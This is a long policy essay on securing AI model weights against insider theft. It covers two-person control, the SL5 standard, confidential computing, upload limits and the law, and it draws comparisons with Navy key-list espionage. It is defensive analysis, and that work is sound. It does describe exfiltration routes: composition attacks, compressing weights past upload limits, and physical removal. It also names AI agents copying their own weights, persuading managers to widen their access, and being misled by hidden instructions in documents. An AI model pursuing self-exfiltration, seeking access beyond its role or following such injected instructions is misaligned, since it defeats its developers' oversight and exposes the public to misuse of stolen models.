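The Security Level 5 Task Force began work in March 2025 on making RAND's highest security level, level 5, achievable. Two months later it had about 40 members and wanted US AI companies to be able to adopt level 5 within three years (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). Lisa Thiergart leads it with Phil Reiner, who heads a policy institute in California. Its participants include decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

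In March 2026 the group published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. The group hopes that a company that has prepared could move to level 5 within six months of deciding to. The draft is meant to protect against an operation equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

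The draft has two rules that require a second person. The first, dual authorisation, requires two authorised people to approve sensitive commands, especially those that involve the weights or the cryptographic keys protecting them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a "custodian", someone who has passed the most demanding of five grades of vetting. A company can enforce the rule through approval software or by splitting a key between the two people. Splitting the key prevents even an administrator who controls the software from bypassing the rule.

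The draft takes its basic wording on dual authorisation from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion, and to weigh the danger of delay when public safety requires an immediate response.

The second rule applies to the secure rooms and buildings that house the system. Only custodians may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues call this two-person integrity, but it is closer to what the Navy calls a no-lone zone, because neither person has to watch what the other is typing.

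The draft partly makes up for this by limiting what anyone can type. The machines that hold the most sensitive weights sit in an inner network where no one can write and run code on the spot. Engineers must have their code tested and cryptographically signed before it goes in. Most experiments run outside the inner network.

Thiergart and colleagues justify dual authorisation partly by the limits of private vetting, since a company cannot run a government clearance programme. They leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough without government help. They also count AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat, but leave the specific defences to later drafts. Developers have already given AI some of the second person's work. In 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files.

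The draft's acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head and a former head at Google DeepMind. According to the draft, contributing does not imply agreement with everything in it. These contributions are also not evidence that any of the companies has adopted the rules.

### Processors that decrypt the weights internally

An approver cannot stop an engineer from copying weights that lie unencrypted in a machine she controls. Confidential computing is a way to keep them encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of a processor. It resembles the cipher machines that accept an encrypted key and have no way to output it. The process has four steps:

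1. The manufacturer gives each accelerator a secret key of its own, which stays inside the chip.
2. When the accelerator starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with that key.
3. A separate computer that controls access to the weights checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved list. If both are right, it sends what the accelerator needs to decrypt the weights, in a form that only that accelerator can use.
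4. The accelerator decrypts the weights internally, runs the model and outputs only its answers.

Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected area of the machine, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted files. RAND includes it in its fourth security level and requires the protected area to resist physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside that area and never leave it. The area must run only code that the company has audited and signed, and that code must be unable to output the weights.

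These conditions shift much of the trust to the people who audit and sign the code. If one engineer can sign a program alone, he can sign one that copies the weights, and the processor will run it. Two-party authorisation is still necessary, but for signing software rather than opening files.

Signed code can also leak weights without any single instruction to copy them. RAND gives the example of a program that reads one weight from a chosen position. The program looks harmless, but running it for every position reveals the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, and in March 2026 they found nothing in current accelerators to prevent it. They suggested fixing the permitted operations in advance and checking that no combination of them could leak the weights, but this would make the system more complicated to build.

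Another gap is that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to do this itself, so that the weights stay safe even if someone has compromised the rest of the computer. They also note that commercial products are not designed to withstand physical attacks, which a spy inside a data centre might attempt. Hardware features take years to develop, so they urge companies to negotiate with chip makers early.

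For its fifth security level, RAND proposed a sealed device that would hold the weights, run and fine-tune the model, and do nothing else. No individual or group could access the weights except through a few fixed operations. Banks and internet companies already use similar devices for their most important cryptographic keys, but in 2024 RAND knew of no such device for AI models.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its security and safety plans, lists a study of whether the company could use the method throughout model development as one of several candidate projects in February 2026. The company chose two others that April.

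### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic aimed its 2025 safeguards at criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic insiders", among others. It left out "sophisticated insiders", employees working for a foreign state, and state hackers who target the company specifically.

Anthropic distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill. A basic insider has no permanent or temporary access to the systems that process weights. A sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to them. By that definition, Walker was a sophisticated insider when he photocopied a key list.

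The exclusion covers everyone who could submit a request under two-party control. The control still applied to those employees and would have made theft harder, but Anthropic did not claim its safeguards would stop them. In 2025, two-party control was mainly a defence against outsiders who had taken over an employee's account.

The definition came from version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025. The policy sets out how the company's safeguards should grow with its models' abilities. Version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead centers on published goals, regular risk reports, and recommendations for the whole industry.

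The new version seems to close the gap on insiders, at least as an aim. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that the ASL-3 measures continue and that security must now cover insider threats. He also reported that Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's fourth security level. Guarding against a chief executive is demanding because that person can pressure both the requester and the approver. Anthropic's recommendation to the industry is also weaker than a commitment to do this itself.

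In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) set out its goals as of 19 October 2026. It plans to keep protections at least as rigorous as the ASL-3 ones, although the particular tools may change, and it warns that it cannot guarantee a given level of effectiveness against future attackers. Three of its plans bear on insiders:

- By 1 January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or by AI systems.
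- By 1 July 2027 it aims to have made "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements, including some to the physical security of its data centres.
- It plans to run some models on isolated networks in the near future.

Anthropic has changed its mind about isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, but it had put other work ahead of the matching physical security.

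Much of this information comes from Anthropic itself. The company has had outside audits, and in 2025 it held certificates under several general security standards, including ISO 27001. An early audit of the design of its ASL-3 controls led to suggested improvements. These audits and certificates are better evidence than the company's word, but the 2025 report includes no audit results for two-party control itself, such as whether testers tried to bypass it. The public roadmap also omits details that might help an attacker. Only full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can read the full version.

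Outside checking may improve. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of the company's Risk Reports and must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log for its policy. The first report under the new policy, published in 2026, has a section on notable security controls. An outside reviewer could test whether those controls work as described. Pentagon auditors did this at NSA sites and found unlocked server racks.

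Partners host some of Anthropic's models, so Anthropic also depends on their staff to protect the weights. In 2025 it required them to have controls equivalent to its own, including code review by several people and approval before anyone deployed a model. A theft at a partner would be as damaging as one at Anthropic, so the partner's approvers matter just as much.

RAND's experts believed that many organisations, including some outside AI, had already introduced many of the measures in its five levels, especially those in the lower levels. This was a general judgement, so it is weak evidence of whether any particular developer requires two people to approve access to its weights.

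### Laws and the White House accord

According to GovAI, company frameworks like Anthropic's became a basis for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes similar duties that start in New York on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

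These laws let each company decide much of what goes into its framework, so whether they lead to two-party control of weights seems to depend largely on what each developer promises. Illinois goes further on checking by requiring large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for regulating advanced AI that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. A duty to report such incidents would help governments respond to a theft only if the company noticed it, and nobody in the Navy noticed Walker's copying.

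The White House accord of September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Two-party authorisation would fit among these controls, and an auditor could test it by requesting the weights without a second person's approval, but it is not yet clear whether the standards will mention it.

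## Where does the comparison between keys and model weights hold, and where does it fail?

AI developers have adopted the second approver from older security practice, and some people want them to adopt much more of it. Whether they should depends partly on how closely model weights resemble a key list. A thief can copy either and leave the original in place, but the two differ in size, how long they stay useful, and what the owner can do after a theft.

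| | Navy key list before 1985 | Weights of a leading AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At most 930 numbers for a month of KW-7 settings | Terabytes |
| Copies in use | One set per station; KL-7 networks had 2 to 2,188 holders | Identical copies on serving machines, research machines, backups and partners' sites |
| Who needs access | The custodian and the radiomen on each watch | Programs, all day; some staff, occasionally |
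| Useful life | One day for new messages, years for recorded ones | Until equally capable models are easy to get |
| After a theft | Replace the key; recorded messages stay exposed | No way to recall or disable the stolen copy |
| How anyone would notice | An informer, or the enemy's behaviour | Possibly unusual outbound traffic or an odd entry in an access log |

### What carries over

Even if a company kept an inventory of every approved copy of its weights and checked each file for changes, the inventory would still balance after a theft, as the Navy's did. Two of the RAND researchers give the same warning in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*. An access log is better than the Navy's hand receipts because software writes it at the moment of access. But it records only access that passes through the logging system, so an administrator who copies a backup some other way may leave no entry.

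As with keys, the people with the most access to weights are the most dangerous. Walker could steal keys because his job was to look after them. At an AI company, the nearest equivalents are the engineers who run the storage, sign the software that reads the weights and maintain the logs. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report on weights, lists ways for an attacker to exploit such people, including bribery, extortion and getting a candidate hired.

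The reasons for not letting custodians choose their partners also apply to approvers. Approval software can pick an approver at random from a pool, which is easier than rewriting a ship's duty roster. But the people who best understand a request often work beside the person making it. A company could ask for one approver from the same team and another from elsewhere, though this would take a third person's time.

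Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list compulsory holidays and rotation of duties for companies facing capable state attackers, so that irregularities come to light while the usual person is away. The Navy's rules for keys do not seem to have included these measures. They would have done little against someone photographing keys, but they might work against an engineer who has to keep a hidden copying program running for weeks.

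### One theft is enough

When the NSA learned that someone had lost a key, it could issue another, which protected everything sent after the change.

Nobody can do this with weights, because the stolen file works on any suitable computers. According to RAND, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into), which he might infer from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thiergart pointed out in a May 2025 talk that the thief can also remove the developer's safety training. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

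Encryption does not solve this. A company can encrypt its weights and change the key whenever it suspects a leak, but the new key doesn't protect copies that a thief already has. Someone who copied the encrypted file last year can still open it with last year's key, just as the Soviets could use a stolen key to read messages they had already recorded. The company therefore has to guard and destroy its old keys as carefully as the Navy did.

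A company can withdraw people's access within minutes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends strong identity checks on privileged users and rapid revocation when something looks wrong. Revoking an account can stop a theft in progress, but it does nothing about a finished one. Discovering a theft late was still very useful to the NSA, but it is much less useful to an AI developer.

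Occasional lapses therefore matter more for model weights. A disloyal custodian whose partner looks away three or four times a year can copy only the key lists in the safe on those days, but an engineer with the same number of chances needs only one to copy the whole model.

The NSA also limited each loss by giving different networks different keys. A developer cannot divide a model this way, because every copy contains the whole model, so a theft from the least protected site does as much damage as a theft from any other. The developer could, however, make each site's copy identifiable. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested forensic watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the weights that identify a stolen copy, and found them cheap and reasonably hard to defeat. If each site's copy had its own pattern, investigators could tell which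 site a stolen copy came from. That might deter some insiders, but investigators would first have to recover the copy.

Weights lose value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing power, and so would have less reason to steal it. But a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so two years later, although by then other models may be able to as well.

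### Limiting what can leave

The size of the weights is the one difference that clearly helps the defender. Each KW-7 setting was a number from 1 to 30, which takes five bits, so a month of keys came to at most 4,650 bits. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, about 1.7 billion times as much. Walker could fit a month of keys on a frame or two of film, but a thief who sends weights over a network has to get a very large file past any monitoring on the connection.

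A company can slow the copying of model weights by limiting the rate at which data leaves the building. At 10 gigabits per second, one terabyte takes 8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

| Outbound limit | One terabyte | The same file compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
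| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 83 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days |

An outbound limit works without recognising the thief or knowing how he got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Unlike custody accounting, the limit measures the information itself, so any copy that leaves over the network uses up some of the allowance.

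*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic already limits outbound data. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce such a limit around the machines that hold the most sensitive weights, so that it would hold even if every other measure failed.

A developer that sells access to a model also has to send out its answers. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a Redwood Research post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates whether those answers would fit under a useful upload limit. Its example is a future 100-terabyte model that writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in all. At one bit per token, the books would total 100 terabytes, the size of the model. At a tenth of a bit per token, they would total 10 terabytes, so even a thief who took over every outgoing bit would get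 only a tenth of the model.

Ordinary text takes far more than a tenth of a bit per token, so the scheme depends on compression. A weaker model, whose theft the company could accept, runs both inside and outside the limit. It predicts the strong model's answer, and the inner machines send only the data needed to correct the prediction. In an experiment with small models this took less than one bit per token, but Redwood Research thought a tenth of a bit unlikely without further work. The calculation covers only text, and a service that produces pictures, speech or video needs a looser limit because these are much larger.

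*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests putting the strictest limits on the most capable models. The strongest model would answer short questions from a weaker one, which would write the full reply to the user. This protects the strongest model's weights but makes the service slower or its answers worse.

### What weakens the limit

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Brown and colleagues shrank a small open model about 16 times with little loss of ability after some further training, and they saw signs that larger models might compress better. They estimate that such methods could shorten a theft from months to days. The gain may be smaller in practice, because developers often store models at a half or a quarter of their original size.

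The shorter time also gives the defender fewer chances to notice. If the security team has a 1 percent chance each day of spotting a theft in progress, it would catch the thief about 61 percent of the time over 93 days, but only about 6 percent of the time over six days. A limit that seems strict enough for the full file may be too loose for a compressed one, so a company should set it for the smallest useful version of the model.

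Ordinary work also involves large transfers, such as backups and copies for partners. If these go over the same connections as everything else, the limit has to be high enough to allow them, and a stolen copy can pass for a routine one. Thiergart and colleagues would instead have people carry anything above the limit between sites on encrypted storage devices. They admit that this might make training one model across several distant data centres infeasible. It would also bring back the military's couriers and sealed packages, and the need for two people to send and receive each package.

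An insider with physical access can steal model weights without using the network. Brown and colleagues assume that their attacker cannot plug in a storage device, but someone with Walker's access could. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so a model is no harder to hide at the door than a roll of Minox film. Redwood Research proposes a building with one entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups of five and watch one another. This extends two-person integrity to five people, in a building that staff would rarely need to enter.

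Finally, someone who controls the machines could use the model without removing it. Redwood Research considers this serious, but probably less so than losing the weights, because the company might notice and stop it.

Redwood Research estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent all theft except physical theft, and about a 60 percent chance that they would be a useful extra defence. These are guesses by someone who says he is not a security expert, and how well the limits would work depends on traffic figures that only the companies have.

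### When the insider is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, often with little supervision. It needs credentials, such as passwords or digital tokens, to use other systems. An agent that maintains a developer's software might have credentials for the storage that holds the weights, which would put it in a position much like Walker's. The comparison with keys also fails here, because a model running as an agent might be able to copy its own weights, while a key list could not open the safe.

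*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines a human insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways", and argues that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". Paul Martin, who once ran the British centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, expect AI systems to have access to more information than human staff, because organisations use them to process large amounts of it. They also warn that an agent could gain further access by persuading a manager that its job requires it.

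Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar case in October 2026 in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He wrote that companies should treat models "like insider risks" because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He wanted the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that he set out seven rules, including an emergency brake. Microsoft sells software for managing company systems, so the advice suits its business, but the principle that a program must not be able to bypass its own restrictions dates from the 1970s.

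If an engineer requests access to model weights and a colleague approves the request, two people have judged it, but if an AI agent makes the request, a single approval provides only one human judgement. A company that wants two human judgements therefore needs two human approvers whenever the requester is an agent.

A second agent is a poor substitute for either of them, especially if both agents run the same model. Two people paired at random are unlikely to be disloyal at the same time, which is why the chance was 1 in 1,000,000 in the earlier illustration. Two copies of one model have the same weaknesses. If a hidden instruction in a document can mislead the agent that makes the request, it may well mislead the agent that checks it, and the chance of a joint failure is then closer to 1 in 1,000. Rotating the approvers does not help if they are all copies of the same model.

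As a partial remedy, Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other's work, much as colleagues notice one another's odd behaviour. Nadella also wants models to test each other, but warns that a company can end up with one opaque model watching another. Different vendors' models may also share some weaknesses. Fear of prison must also deter some people from signing for a thief, but Martin and Mercer note that it is unclear whether anyone can hold an AI meaningfully accountable.

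The main objection to human approvers is the workload. Suppose 1,000 agents each make ten requests a day and a person takes two minutes to consider each one. That is 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working eight hours, and requiring two approvers would double it. People who spend all day approving requests will soon stop reading them. A sensible division is to let a model refuse requests but never grant them, and to reserve two-person approval for rare steps such as exporting weights or raising an outbound limit. Most agents would then have no credentials for the weights.

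### The argument over military rules

The first reason to copy the military's rules is the kind of attacker AI companies face. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to withstand the largest state operations, and a state can bribe employees or get its own agents hired. Insiders have already stolen from AI companies. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart cited an engineer who had left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. She also argued that strong security would remain necessary even if China caught up, because rivals would then have more reason to sabotage each other's models. Two-person control also helps against sabotage, since it covers changing the weights as well as copying them.

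Nevo argues that market forces alone will not produce this level of protection, although companies have strong reasons to protect their property. A company whose weights are stolen suffers a commercial loss, but much of the risk that the thief will use the model to cause harm falls on the public.

Thiergart also argued against adopting government practice whole. She told the same audience that security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that many of its technical staff, some of them irreplaceable, are not US citizens. She thought that dividing information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would slow research too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She proposed reusing government methods where they fit and inventing new ones elsewhere.

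Under the draft standard from her group, staff would fill in a private version of the government's background form, and the company would screen those in the most sensitive posts again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen staff from other countries to an equal standard, or how closely a company may monitor employees under the privacy laws of California and Illinois.

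Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found the same division among the experts they consulted about protecting research techniques. Some with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states. At the highest level, the measures include travel restrictions and living quarters on site. Neither side disputed the threat or the expense, but they disagreed about whether the secrets justified the measures. The answer may differ for weights, which a company can keep in a few guarded places.

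Clearances are among the hardest military measures for an AI company to copy, and they did not stop Walker or Whitworth, who both held them. One case is not enough to tell how many other spies the clearance system kept out. But a company can require two people at the safe, or its equivalent, without having cleared staff, and that requirement would have made the key thefts much harder.

Better technical controls reduce how often a company needs the second person, but they don't eliminate the need. A limit on outbound data works without anyone's attention, but an administrator can change it. If one engineer alone can raise the limit from 1 megabit to 10 gigabits per second for 15 minutes, a terabyte can leave in that time.
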